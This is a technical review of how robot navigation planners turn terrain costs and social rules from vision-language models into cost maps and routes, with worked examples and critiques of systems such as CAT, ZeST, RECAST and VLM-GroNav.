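# Vision-language models as sources of terrain costs and social rules for robot navigation

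## How a robot turns costs into a route, and what a language model adds

To reach a goal without hitting anything, most mobile robots use software that divides the surroundings into small squares, gives each square a number called a cost for driving through it, and searches for the route with the lowest total cost. These costs used to come from the shapes that the robot's sensors measure and from rules that engineers write by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used answers from vision-language models and large language models, which learn from very large collections of pictures and text. Given a photograph, such a model can answer that a delivery robot in a park should stay on the path, or that the floor behind the tape has wet paint on it. An answer of this kind is a common-sense prior, a judgment based on the model's training and available before the robot has any evidence of its own.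 Its usefulness depends on how the software uses it to calculate a route.

### The cost map and its two planners

A robot's map of its surroundings begins with range sensors. A lidar sweeps laser beams around the robot and measures how far each one travels; a depth camera measures distance at every pixel. As Lu explained in *Contextualized Robot Navigation* (2014), each laser beam shows that something solid stands where the beam ended and that the space between there and the sensor is clear. Software records both in the cost map, a grid in which each cell holds the cost of driving through it. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), the open-source software that Lu worked on, that cost is a whole number from 0 to 255, where 0 means free ground, 254 means an obstacle, and 255 means unknown. Cells so close to an obstacle that the robot's body would touch it get 253, which lets the software treat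 the robot as a single point when planning a route. Further out, the cost falls exponentially with distance, so planned routes tend to keep away from walls.

Two programs then read the grid. The global planner works on a map of the whole area, such as one floor of a building, and runs a shortest-path search like Dijkstra's algorithm to produce a line of points from the robot to the goal. The local planner works on a small window around the robot. It repeatedly generates a set of short movements that the motors can carry out, scores each one, and sends the one with the lowest cost to the wheels. Nav2, the current version of the software, keeps this division but calls the local planner the controller, according to its *Navigation Concepts*.

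The score that decides between movements is a weighted sum. For a robot among people, Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, whose system takes its social term from a vision-language model, write it as

$$C = \alpha \, C_{\text{goal}} + \beta \, C_{\text{obst}} + \gamma \, C_{\text{social}}$$

The first term favours movement toward the goal, the second discourages collisions, and the third is the social cost, which penalises behaviour that people would find improper or uncomfortable. An engineer picks their weights, α, β and γ. Doubling γ has the same effect as doubling every social penalty, so a model's score is meaningful only once someone has decided how much it counts relative to distance and danger.

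For the global planner, Lu defines the cost of a path as the sum of the costs of its cells, plus a constant, P, for every step. Without P, the planner would take a detour of any length to avoid a cell with a slightly higher cost.

### Four cells of grass

A robot is at one side of a small park. The direct route to its goal is 10 cells long, 6 of paved path and 4 of grass. A detour that stays on the path is 30 cells long. Each path cell costs 1 and each grass cell costs *g*, so the planner compares 6 + 4*g* with 30.

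With grass at 5, the direct route costs 26 and the robot drives over the grass. With grass at 7, the direct route costs 34 and the robot takes the detour, which is three times as long. The routes tie at 6. Two sensible people could easily disagree by the 2 points that change the route here, yet raising the score from 1 to 5, or from 7 to 50, changes nothing. If the detour were 60 cells long, the routes would tie at 13.5. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether 5 or 7 is the correct cost for grass in general, because the score affects the route only in comparison with the cost of the path and the length of the detour.

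Any finite cost is a soft cost. If a parked van blocks the detour, the planner will take the grass whether its cost is 7 or 700, because no other route is left. A hard exclusion removes the cells from the search, so with the van in place the robot stays where it is. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* describes one tool that does both. An operator paints a mask over the map. The robot never enters areas where the mask value is 100. It may enter areas with values from 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the sooner the planner tries to get it out again. The operator should normally apply the mask to both the global and local planners' cost maps. A mask in the global map alone bends routes around the zone, while a mask in the local map alone stops the robot at the edge of a zone that the route still crosses.

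The choice between a soft cost and a hard exclusion also affects how serious a mistake is. Wrongly giving a lawn a cost of 7 makes the robot drive 20 extra cells, while wrongly excluding it can leave the robot stranded. Giving a staircase a cost when it should be excluded is worse than either.

Flips of this sort also turn up where nobody has drawn a boundary. Lu studied a common way of keeping robots away from people, a smooth hill of cost centred on the person, in the shape of a bell curve with height *A* and width σ. Passing at distance *y*, instead of straight over the middle, changes the cost of the route by

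$$\Delta C(y) = 2Py + A\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\left(e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

The first term is the extra driving, out to the side and back, at P per step. The second is the saving from crossing a lower part of the hill. With *A* at 98 and σ at 100, the planner swings wide of the person when P is 55 but drives straight over the top of the hill when P is 56, and no value of P yields a route in between. This happens because the cost has two low points, one at zero and one at about 1.6σ, and the one at zero becomes the lower of the two when P/*A* rises past roughly 0.57. Widening the hill seems cautious, but it sometimes also makes the robot switch to the straight route. An engineer who tunes the hill by hand can watch the robot and notice the switch, but when a model supplies new numbers in every new place, nobody has watched how the robot drives with them.

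### What shape leaves out

The traversability of a piece of ground is how suitable it is for a particular robot to cross. Geometric methods usually estimate it from height and slope measured by range sensors, and they can misjudge grass. *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024) reports a test in which researchers steered a four-legged ANYmal robot through Wytham Woods in Oxford. Tall grass appeared as spikes in the height map, and two geometric methods, one with hand-set rules and one learned, classed it as impassable. Gasparino, Sivakumar and Chowdhary (2024), in *WayFASTER*, add mud and snow to the list of ground that geometric methods misjudge. These methods can make mud seem safer than it is, since a wheel may sink into mud that is perfectly smooth.

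A curtain causes the same problem indoors. In *Interactive Navigation in Environments with Traversable Obstacles*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot dog to bring medicine to a patient behind a ward curtain, but the lidar registered the curtain as an obstacle, so the planner found no path. A geometric map may also make the opposite mistake and miss a flat cable, as Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *NAVPATCH*. They add that a traffic cone often calls for a keep-out area larger than the cone itself. Wet paint and a private lawn are harder still, because their shape gives the robot no reason to avoid them.

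Lidar can cope with plants. According to *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025), its research group's earlier system, ForestTrav, used learned features of lidar data to assess complex vegetation in real time, well enough to navigate safely. *Wild Visual Navigation* and *WayFASTER* used cameras and the robot's own driving to learn that tall grass is passable. Tall grass is therefore a rather weak argument for consulting a language model, at least for a robot that has time to practise. The paint and the lawn make a better one, since a robot can't learn who owns a private lawn by driving over it, however often it does so.

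### From hand-written distances to maps that answer to words

Engineers first handled such cases by writing the rules themselves. Lu's dissertation recounts how Sisbot and colleagues set costs that rise closer to a person, using recommendations based on live trials, and how Kirby and colleagues added a preference for passing on the right. Both used soft costs, in Kirby's case because social conventions are tendencies that people bend. Social force models, which came from crowd simulation, did a similar job by treating each pedestrian as exerting a force that pushes the robot away.

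Lu tested a rule of this kind on 30 people, who carried boxes along a corridor about 1.5 metres wide while a robot came the other way. For half of them, the robot moved aside early because its planner used a cost that sloped from 140 on the person's side of the corridor down to 20 on the other. Those people did not walk significantly faster than the ones who met a robot using the ordinary planner, although the study was too small to rule out a benefit. Parking the robot clearly helped, as people averaged 1.25 metres per second past a stationary robot and 1.18 past a moving one.

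ROS used to keep all costs in a single grid, so once the software had added a personal-space cost to a wall's cost, it could not separate them again. *Layered costmaps for context-sensitive navigation* (Lu, Hershberger and Smart, 2014) gave each kind of information its own layer. On every update, the software first finds the area each layer needs to change. The layers then write their values in turn to a master grid, the only grid the planners read. A layer can add to the existing values, replace them or keep the larger of the old and new values. Later systems use this design because a planner works the same way whether a layer's values come from a laser or a language model. Lu's own layers already included caution zones, which could add a cost to an area such as a kitchen, but a person had to mark the area.

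Two kinds of model made it possible for a robot to find the kitchen by name. A large language model (LLM) learns mainly from text, and roboticists use it to parse instructions and assign scores to words. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text. Some VLMs answer questions about a picture, while others measure how well a phrase fits it. CLIP, a widely used model of the second kind, converts the picture and the phrase into two long lists of numbers and compares them. Open-vocabulary segmentation makes this comparison for each pixel, so it can mark the parts of an image that match any phrase the user supplies, without a fixed list of classes. Grounding links a word to the right place in the image and on the map.

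Grounding was the weak point of *LM-Nav* (Shah, Osiński and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this type. GPT-3, an LLM, picked the landmarks out of a written instruction, CLIP matched them to photographs from an earlier drive, and a separate navigation model did the driving. The route search used another weighted sum, match scores minus a penalty for distance. When the team removed the penalty, planning success in the larger test environment fell from 80 to 20 percent. Over 20 instructions, covering more than 6 kilometres, the full system succeeded about four times in five. GPT-3 extracted the landmarks correctly every time. The failures came from landmarks that the system could not locate in the photographs; in one run CLIP missed a fire hydrant and the robot went round the wrong side of a building. LM-Nav also discarded everything in an instruction except the landmarks, so it would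 ignore the words "very slowly" in a request to pass a dog very slowly.

*Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (Huang, Mees and colleagues, 2022) describes VLMaps, a system that builds a grid map whose cells can be matched with words. It runs a segmentation model over the robot's video to get a list of numbers for each pixel, then uses the pixel's depth to find the matching grid cell. Each cell stores the average of its lists. The system then labels each cell with the best match from a given set of words. Each robot can have its own list of obstacles, so a wheeled robot goes round a table while a drone, with "table" left off its list, flies over it. VLMaps works zero-shot, meaning without training examples from the task or the place. In simulation the robot reached 59 percent of its object goals, against 85 percent with a perfect map, and a real robot completed 10 of 20 instructions.

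The VLMaps obstacle map holds only ones and zeros, and a person writes the list. Zhang and colleagues gave part of that work to GPT-3.5. When told to go through the curtain and watch out for the chair, it returns "curtain, 1; chair, 0". A detector then draws a box around each object in the camera image. Lidar points inside the curtain's box get cost 0 and all others get 254, but cells where the two boxes overlap stay blocked for safety. The speaker had already given permission by saying "go through", so the model did not have to judge whether a curtain is something to walk through.

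### Four ways into the planner

Later systems ask for that judgment, and the answer can enter the planner in several ways. A terrain score sets the cost of crossing a kind of ground, like the 5 or the 7 in the park, which the planner can weigh against distance. A marked area is a region that the software projects from the image onto the map, then assigns a cost, excludes or clears. BehAV, which converts written rules of behaviour into costs on the map, is an example. A social cost, as in VLM-Social-Nav, applies to a movement instead of a place, so the same square metre of corridor can have a low cost at one speed and a high cost at another.

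In the remaining method, the planner prepares several collision-free routes, such as the 10-cell and 30-cell routes in the park, and the model picks one. Sun and colleagues describe CoNVOI, which selects local trajectories to suit the scene, as a system of this type. Grass is never assigned a cost, so there is no score that could change from 5 to 7. But this also means that an engineer who wants to know why the robot crossed the lawn has no number to look up.

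## Scoring terrain from images and robot descriptions

Most systems turn terrain names into cost-map values in five steps. An engineer or a model lists names for the kinds of terrain the robot may encounter, and a segmentation model finds the pixels that match each name. A language model gives each name a score for the robot in question. Software then combines the matches with the scores and projects the result from the image onto the ground. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) presents the Capability-Aware Traversability system (CAT), which keeps these steps separate enough to follow one at a time.

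### From names to pixels to scores

CAT works with ten terrain names. It passes them, along with each camera image, to CLIPSeg, the open-vocabulary segmentation model from *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts* (2021). For every name, CLIPSeg returns a raw match value, or logit, at each pixel. A logit can be any number, and a larger one means a better match. CAT then converts the logits at each pixel into shares that sum to one, using a function called the softmax. If $\ell_c(p)$ is the logit for terrain $c$ at pixel $p$, and the list has $C$ names, the share is

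$$S_c(p) = \frac{e^{\ell_c(p)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j(p)}}$$

Capezzuto and colleagues treat these shares as class probabilities, which assumes that one of the names on the list is right.

The shares are the same for every robot. The robot comes in through a vector of $C$ scores, $v_r$, which holds one number per terrain. To fill it in, the team gave the VLM Qwen3-VL a sample of images from the dataset and a written description of the robot's physical profile, and it returned a traversability score for each terrain. This takes one query per dataset and robot, so no VLM has to answer while the robot is driving. CAT multiplies each share by the matching score, and adding up the products gives a single number per pixel:

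$$T_r(p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{r,c}\, S_c(p)$$

CAT feeds the ten products to a trained network instead of adding them. *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation* (Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues, 2026) does add the products, but it uses 16 learned prototypes in place of the terrain names.

### One staircase, two robots

Suppose the list has three names, pavement, grass and stairs, and the camera sees a flight of steps. In this invented example, the logits at one pixel are 1 for pavement, 0 for grass and 2 for stairs.

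| Terrain | Share of the pixel | Wheeled robot's score | Legged robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0.245 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grass | 0.090 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Stairs | 0.665 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Sum of share × score | | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The planner needs a cost, so an engineer has to convert the score *T* into a number that rises as *T* falls. With a cost of 1 + 9(1 − *T*), each cell of steps has a cost of 7.3 for the wheeled robot and 3.0 for the legged robot. If four such cells replace the grass in the park from the previous section, where the routes tied at a cost of 6 per grass cell, the wheeled robot takes the 30-cell detour and the legged robot climbs the steps, as each should.

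The wheeled robot's score for stairs was zero, but the pixel still scored 0.30 because a third of it was assigned to pavement and grass. If the detour were 60 cells long, the direct route would cost 35 and the wheeled robot would take the stairs. The weighted sum gives stairs a soft cost when they should be excluded outright. Using only the score of the most probable name would fix this pixel, but a pixel split 51 to 49 between pavement and stairs would then count as perfect pavement. Stairs probably need a separate rule, such as blocking every cell where their share exceeds some limit.

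To transfer the scores from pixels to the map, the software needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. If the camera's focal length is 500 pixels, a point 5 metres ahead that appears 100 pixels to the right of the image centre lies 1 metre to the right of the camera's line of sight. The software combines the point's position relative to the camera with the robot's own position and writes the score into the matching map cell, so an error in the distance puts even a correct score in the wrong place.

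### Ground that is on no list

Now the camera sees a pond, but the list still has only pavement, grass and stairs. None of these matches well, so the logits are −4, −5 and −6. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it returns shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as for logits of 6, 5 and 4. The pond is therefore treated as about two-thirds pavement and scores 0.81 for the wheeled robot and 0.92 for the legged one. The low logits showed that no name fitted, but making the shares sum to one discarded that information.

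Capezzuto and colleagues acknowledge that terrain missing from the list inherits the score of the nearest class. CLIPSeg chooses that class by how closely the image matches its name, which has little to do with whether a wheel will sink. CAT is partly protected because its network also receives image and depth features. It gave a low score to a person, which was not on the list, but one example is weak evidence that it handles unlisted classes well.

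A catch-all label can cover pixels that match none of the named terrains, but the engineer must then decide what cost to give them. *CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) adds prompts such as "background" and gives unassigned pixels zero cost. *OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026), which makes cost maps from satellite images, gives unassigned pixels the highest cost on the map. The robot may drive into an unrecognized pond under the first rule, or take a long detour around a harmless patch of wood chips under the second.

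Saucedo, Kunnath and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid the softmax altogether. Their forest system has no model that answers questions or assigns scores to names. CLIPSeg is the only VLM in it, and engineers write two lists of prompts, a positive one with entries like "trail" and "clear path" and a negative one with entries like "fallen log" and "rock". Each prompt produces a confidence between 0 and 1 at each pixel. If *P* is the sum of the positive confidences and *N* the sum of the negative ones, the traversability is

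$$T = \frac{1+P}{2+P+N}\left(1 - \frac{2}{2+P+N}\right)$$

The fraction in front of the bracket estimates how likely the pixel is to be passable, and the bracketed term lowers that estimate when there is little evidence. A pixel that matches nothing has *P* = *N* = 0 and gets a traversability of 0, so the robot would treat the pond as impassable.

The formula can produce odd scores. A pixel that perfectly matches one negative prompt, and no others, scores 0.11, which is better than the score for unknown ground. With three positive prompts, even a perfect match on all three scores only 0.48, and adding a synonym for "trail" raises the score of every trail. TRACE keeps only points above a threshold, so anyone who edits the prompt lists should check the threshold again.

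From the remaining points, TRACE fits a left and a right edge to the path and gives them to the robot's controller as soft limits. The paper compares TRACE's traversable ground with human labels on GOOSE, a set of off-road images, and measures overlap as the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The overlap was 0.67 for stable ground, 0.33 for granular ground and 0.002 for obstacles, which is the right order. The paper reports no such figures for its learned baseline, WayFAST (the forerunner of WayFASTER), and compares it with TRACE on sample images instead. TRACE marked out areas with a steadier slope than a second baseline, which finds path edges by lidar alone. In northern Sweden, a wheeled Husky robot using TRACE followed an overgrown forest road and a narrow hiking trail. These two demonstrations give little evidence of how often TRACE would fail, because the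 paper doesn't count successes and failures. TRACE's prompts also contain no description of the robot, so a legged machine would get the same map as the Husky.

### How much the robot's description changes

CAT was designed to distinguish between such robots. Its network learned from recorded drives, in which the robot's path marks passable ground. Segmentation software extended those marks to the surrounding ground, and people corrected the frames where its confidence was low. The VLM's scores were also used in training. If a pixel's suitability score for a robot fell below a fixed threshold, the pixel was labeled impassable for that robot, even if the general mask marked it as passable.

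The team compared CAT with two versions of WayFAST and with W-RIZZ, which learned from people's comparisons of terrain. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random pixel on the path scores higher than a random pixel off it, so 0.5 means guessing. On recordings kept out of training, CAT reached 0.945 and W-RIZZ 0.851, but CAT had been trained on other recordings from the same collections and the other models on a different dataset. On NaviTrace, where people drew the paths they thought a robot should take, CAT and the better version of WayFAST nearly tied, at 0.794 and 0.791. CAT did better, with 0.169 against 0.146, on a second measure that gives more weight to how well the high scores concentrate on the path.

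To test whether the robot's description matters, the team used NaviTrace scenes in which people had drawn different paths for wheeled and legged robots. Switching CAT from its wheeled to its legged profile raised the average score from 0.639 to 0.730 on the legged paths, but only from 0.708 to 0.728 on the wheeled paths. This makes sense, because a legged robot can usually walk wherever a wheeled one can drive.

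A harder test looked only at ground that belonged to one robot's path and not the other's. CAT had to rank the current robot's ground above the other robot's. Its AUROC was 0.567 for the wheeled robot and 0.540 for the legged one. Replacing the VLM's scores with identical values for every terrain lowered these to 0.543 and 0.517. The VLM's scores thus added a little over 0.02, on 55 scenes at most, in a test where random guessing would give 0.5. The gain may be small partly because the network also learns a separate prototype for each robot, which can pick up some of the same differences from the driving data. Still, this is the most direct test here of what a VLM's robot-specific scores contribute.

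In trials on real robots, the legged Spot completed a forest route without a collision in 10 of 10 attempts, and the wheeled TerraSentia avoided a staircase in 7 of 10. No other system was tested for comparison. According to Capezzuto and colleagues, the map had marked the staircase correctly in the three failures. The robot used a simple planner that steers toward the furthest passable point in view, and its path there crossed the marked area. A planner that added up costs along the route might have avoided the staircase.

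### Scoring regions instead of names

*ZeST*, by Gummadi, Gasparino and colleagues (2025), does without the list. Its software divides the image into regions of similar colour and prints a number on each one. GPT-4o then receives the numbered image, a description of the robot and some reference values for the scale, and returns a traversability score for each region. A pond can get its own score if GPT-4o recognises it. *ZeST* also tests a slower segmentation method, whose regions follow the outlines of objects. GPT-4o gave the same answers with both, so the system uses the faster method, which takes 0.1 seconds per image instead of 1.

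ZeST stores the scores in a 3D map, where repeated scores for the same place accumulate. The planner uses their conditional value at risk, an average over only the worst part of the distribution, so a cell with mixed scores gets a higher cost than it would under a plain average. If *R* is this value, the cost of a position is $e^{-w_1 R}$, plus a penalty for places the robot has seldom observed. ZeST omits a separate cost for distance because longer paths accumulate more of these costs anyway.

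That choice implicitly sets how long a detour the planner will accept to avoid bad ground. If *R* runs from 0 to 1, the worst ground costs 1 and perfect ground costs $e^{-w_1}$. If we ignore the penalty, the planner will accept a detour over perfect ground up to $e^{w_1}$ times as long as the direct route over the worst ground. This is 2.7 times as long when $w_1$ is 1 and 20 times when it is 3.

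In an indoor course with a single workable path, ZeST brought a TerraSentia robot to its goal in all 10 runs. NoMaD, a navigation model trained on drives by many robots, succeeded in 5 of 10, and CoNVOI, the system that picks among prepared paths, in 3 of 10. In a forest-like setting, ZeST succeeded in all 5 runs, NoMaD in 3 and CoNVOI in 2. CoNVOI also used GPT-4o, but the ZeST team had rewritten its prompt to ask for traversable, obstacle-free paths, and they suspect that this change caused some of its outdoor failures. No trial ran ZeST's map and planner without GPT-4o's scores, so the results don't show how much those scores contributed. ZeST also uses a lidar, which can detect most indoor obstacles without a language model.

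### Adding objects, headings and gaps

A terrain score doesn't specify which side of a traffic cone the robot should pass. *RECAST* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of judgment in one map, all from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast VLM. The terrain prompt contains a guide to the objects and surfaces to watch for, plus any user requests. The VLM lists what it sees and scores each item from 0 to 1. CLIPSeg finds the pixels that match each item, each pixel takes the score of its most probable label, and the software blurs the map slightly to soften the edges. The VLM makes a new list for each scene, which should leave less ground unlabeled than a fixed list does.

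The other three judgments work as follows:

- Each item that the VLM flags as an obstacle makes a round hole in the map, and the lower its score, the deeper the hole.
- The VLM scores seven vertical strips of the image from 0 to 10, according to how well each suits the instruction and the direction of the goal.
- The VLM names pairs of objects that the robot can pass between, and the software raises the map values in the gap by up to 30 percent.

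RECAST multiplies the four together:

$$M = \left[\frac{1}{\gamma}\, M^T (1 - M^C)\, M^H M^P\right]_0^1$$

Here $M^T$ is the terrain score, $M^C$ the depth of the hole, $M^H$ the heading score and $M^P$ the boost for gaps, which runs from 1 to γ = 1.3. The brackets mean the software clips the result to between 0 and 1. High values are good.

Pavement with a score of 0.9, in a strip that scored 8 out of 10, gets 0.55 in the open. Beside a chair, where the hole is 0.5 deep, it gets 0.28, or 0.36 if the VLM has named the gap as passable. An object with a score of zero makes a hole of depth 1 at its centre, so the product there is zero whatever the values in the other three maps. In the weighted sums of the previous section, a strong enough pull toward the goal could outweigh an obstacle.

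The system then generates candidate paths, scores them on the map and rejects any whose worst stretches score below a threshold. When a person blocked the pavement at night, the robot went across the grass after being told to step onto it if necessary. When the instruction was never to step onto the bumpy grass, the system rejected every candidate path and the robot stopped.

Cho and colleagues tested RECAST in 85 simulated episodes set in a hospital, an office, a warehouse and outdoors. It reached the goal in 77.6 or 80.0 percent of them, depending on which of two trained path generators it used, and in 71.8 percent with an optimiser that needs no training. The best rival system, NavDP, reached the goal in 66.7 percent of episodes when given its coordinates and 21.8 percent without them, so much of the difference between systems in this benchmark may come from whether they are given those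 coordinates.

On a real four-legged robot, RECAST succeeded in 27 of 35 runs over seven campus scenes and collided in 10. NoMaD, the best of the other methods tested, succeeded in 16 and collided in 15. The real-world tests included only the version of NavDP without the goal, so they left out the strongest competing method from the simulation.

The team also added the map's components one at a time, again in simulation. With terrain scores alone, the robot succeeded in 58.8 percent of episodes. Adding the holes around objects raised this to 69.4 percent, adding the heading scores raised it to 74.1, and adding the gaps completed the map and raised it to 77.6. The last gain amounts to three episodes out of 85, so it is weaker evidence than the first. The heading scores also cut collisions from 34.1 to 22.4 percent. Terrain scores seem to account for part of the robot's success, but a robot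 in a busy place needs to know about more than the ground. Even the full map omits anything that CLIPSeg and the object detector miss.

### A number, a ranking or a category

CAT, ZeST and RECAST all ask the model for a number. *PIVOT* (2026) asks GPT-5 for three, estimating power use, vibration and wheel slip, which its software then combines. The planner needs numbers, but they are the hardest kind of answer to justify. Most people could say that gravel is easier to cross than mud, or that a deep ditch is off limits, but few could say why gravel should score 0.7 rather than 0.6. Asking for rankings or categories might therefore produce better answers, though someone else would then have to choose the numbers.

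Schwaiger and colleagues had an LLM, GLM-5.3-Flash, compare terrains in pairs. It wrote 307 rules, 300 ranking one terrain as easier than the other and 7 rating the two as equal. The researchers point out that such a ranking shows which terrain is easier but not by how much. Their training method sets the size of the difference by pushing the two scores at least 0.5 apart. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, at most three levels of difficulty can be spaced this far apart, at 0, 0.5 and 1. With four levels, the training has to accept smaller gaps. The spacing therefore comes largely from the 0.5 setting, which the LLM does not influence.

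The team checked the result against people's judgments of 4,965 pairs of image patches. The program counts two patches as equal if their scores differ by less than a chosen threshold. With the rules alone, it disagreed with people on 27.0, 26.3 and 32.3 percent of pairs at thresholds of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. A program that called every pair equal would disagree on only 35 percent, because people had called 65 percent of the pairs equal. A much simpler method, which measured how well each patch matched the single word "tarmac", did better than the rules at the 0.1 threshold, disagreeing on 23.9 percent. Using 27,281 rules instead of the original 307 gave slightly worse results. Training on people's comparisons of photographs cut the disagreement to 12.3 percent at the 0.25 threshold.

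OVERSEEC, by Rana and colleagues, also starts from an order of preference, but uses an LLM to turn it into numbers. A user might write that roads are best, grass is fine and the baseball field should be avoided. The LLM assigns each class a weight and writes the code that builds the cost map. The team evaluated the routes using ranks instead of weights, because they considered it often intractable to define an ideal cost function from a sentence. Each pixel of a route adds a penalty equal to its terrain's rank minus one. On a map with a baseball field, which the rival segmentation models had no class for, the average penalty over 50 pairs of start and goal was 1,882 for OVERSEEC and 2,950 for the better rival. Routes planned on hand-labelled terrain scored 474. Because the penalty rises as much from road to grass as from trees to buildings, it measures only whether the routes kept to the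 preferred ground, not whether the LLM's weights were sensible.

*Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation* (Germann, Mints and Neubert, 2025) uses four ordered categories, from smooth to forbidden. Seven people rated 254 patches of water in photographs, once for a wheeled Husky and once for a legged Unitree B1, and mostly agreed to within about one category. GPT-4o and three small VLMs then rated the same patches. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, was no higher than 0.51 for any category. The small models' ratings changed with the wording of the prompt, and some replies contained no rating. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so newer models may well do better, but part of the difficulty will remain because a photograph often does not show how deep the water is.

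None of these papers asks the same model the same question in all three forms, so choosing among them is still a matter of judgment. CAT's ablations change how the scores enter the network, and RECAST's ablations remove whole parts of the map. Categories seem the natural choice for hard exclusions, where the size of a number doesn't matter. For soft costs, rankings are easier to check against people's judgments, but they don't show how far apart the terrains' costs should be. A robot's own measurements are a better source for that spacing than a training setting. *Robot Navigation Using Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models in Outdoor Environments* (2024) takes this approach with VLM-GroNav, which updates a VLM's terrain estimates using the slip and sinkage the robot measures as it drives.

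## Correcting terrain scores with driving experience and human feedback

A photograph shows the colour and texture of the ground, but often not how slippery or soft it is. Saucedo and colleagues point out that moss-covered ground and dense grass, which can look alike to a camera, differ drastically in how well they support a robot. Dry asphalt and black ice can also look alike, but Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou (2026) note in *Beyond Semantic Classes* that their friction can differ by a factor of ten. A more capable VLM might make better use of clues such as the weather, but it can't determine friction from a picture that contains no evidence of it. Accumulating repeated scores for the same place, as ZeST does, doesn't help much either, because all the scores come from the same model looking at similar pictures. New information has to come from contact with the ground or from someone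 who knows the terrain.

### A guess that measurements can revise

The model's score can still serve as a starting estimate, which the robot then revises with its own measurements. How far each measurement should move the estimate depends on how uncertain the two are. If the starting estimate is $m_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the measurement is $m_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and their errors are independent, the usual rule weights each by the inverse of its variance:

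$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + m_1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a VLM estimates a wheel slip of 0.2 from an image of a lawn, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The robot then drives onto the lawn and measures a slip of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The inverse-variance weights are 1/0.04 = 25 for the VLM's estimate and 1/0.01 = 100 for the measurement, so the new estimate is (25 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.5)/125 = 0.44. Its standard deviation is about 0.09, slightly smaller than that of the measurement alone.

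Such a revision can change the route. If a cell of grass costs 1 plus 20 times its slip, each cell of grass in the park costs 5 under the guess and 9.8 under the revised estimate. The two routes there tied when a cell of grass cost 6, so the robot drives over the grass before the revision and takes the detour after it.

The rule works only if the standard deviations are accurate. If the VLM had given its guess a standard deviation of 0.05, one measurement would have moved the estimate only to 0.26, and the robot would have needed 16 readings of 0.5 to reach 0.44. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes a system for robots that handle objects. It uses GPT-5 to estimate an object's centre of mass and the uncertainty of that estimate, then combines the result with estimates from touching the object, according to their relative uncertainty. But GPT-5's uncertainty is also a guess, and it would be sounder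 to base it on how far earlier guesses missed. *PIVOT* goes some way towards this, since its developers compared a VLM's predictions with real measurements and built the combined score from the correlations.

Averaging the guess and the measurement to get 0.44 makes sense only if both describe the same kind of ground, and changing the weights doesn't help if they don't. If a road is dry in some places, with a slip of 0.1, and icy in others, with a slip of 0.9, an average of 0.5 is wrong for both. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues therefore store every measurement separately, along with the visual features of the place where it was taken. When the camera sees new ground, their software retrieves the measurements from similar-looking places and keeps them as separate possibilities. If few stored places look similar, it relies more on a starting estimate, which in their system comes from a generative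 model rather than a VLM.

They tested this on a simulated race track with an icy stretch. A controller that used only the starting estimate entered the ice too fast and strayed almost 2 metres from its planned line. With measurements from earlier laps, the error on entry fell to about 0.5 metres. The car also crossed the stretch in 8.1 seconds instead of 9.3, because it no longer had to slow down to recover. But the controller still planned with the average of the possibilities, so it would not take extra care on a road that was probably dry but might be icy.

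### Sinkage and slip as examples in a prompt

*VLM-GroNav* (Elnoor, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to revise the terrain scores, without a formula for the weights. The system starts with an aerial image of the area and a weather report, from which GPT-4o identifies terrain types and gives each a traversability value. Despite the name, a higher value means worse ground, so it works as a cost.

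The robot then measures the ground as it moves. On a legged robot, the software adds up the squares of the forces measured in the joints as a sign of how far the feet sink. It places the sum on a scale from the firmest ground, such as concrete, to the softest, such as loose sand. On a wheeled robot, the software compares the distance and rotation recorded by the wheels with those recorded by the lidar. If the wheels record 2 metres of travel but the lidar records only 1.5, the wheels are slipping.

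Each reading has to be paired with an image of the ground it came from. The camera sees that ground before the robot reaches it, so the software shifts the readings in time to match the images. It then stores each reading as an example, together with the terrain's name and 5-by-5-metre patches of the aerial and camera images. GPT-4o receives these examples in its prompt and returns new values for the terrain, a method called in-context learning. The model itself doesn't change, so removing the examples from the prompt would undo the correction. This method is easy to set up, but engineers can't set how much each reading counts, and GPT-4o might make too much of a single bad step or too little of ten consistent ones.

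Both planners use the new values. For the global planner, the software prints numbered markers on the aerial image, and GPT-4o picks a sequence of them that suits an objective, such as a short route or one that avoids slippery ground. It picks again whenever the values change. The local planner needs faster answers, so it uses CLIP to classify the terrain at three points ahead of the robot, on the left, in the middle and on the right. It then adds a term to the usual weighted sum for each possible movement:

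$$\phi = \min_{p}\; d(p)\,\tau(p)$$

Here $d(p)$ is the distance from the end of the movement to point $p$, and $\tau(p)$ is the value of the terrain there. Suppose the left point is on concrete, with a value of 0.1, and the middle point, 2 metres to its right, is on mud, with a value of 0.8. A movement that ends 1 metre short of the concrete point has a cost of 0.1. One that ends 1 metre short of the mud point has a cost of 0.22, because the distant concrete point gives a lower product than the nearby mud point. The movement towards the concrete has the lower cost, but the two costs differ by much less than the terrain values do. As the formula stands, a movement that ends exactly on the mud point has a cost of zero, so the global planner probably does more to keep the robot out of the mud.

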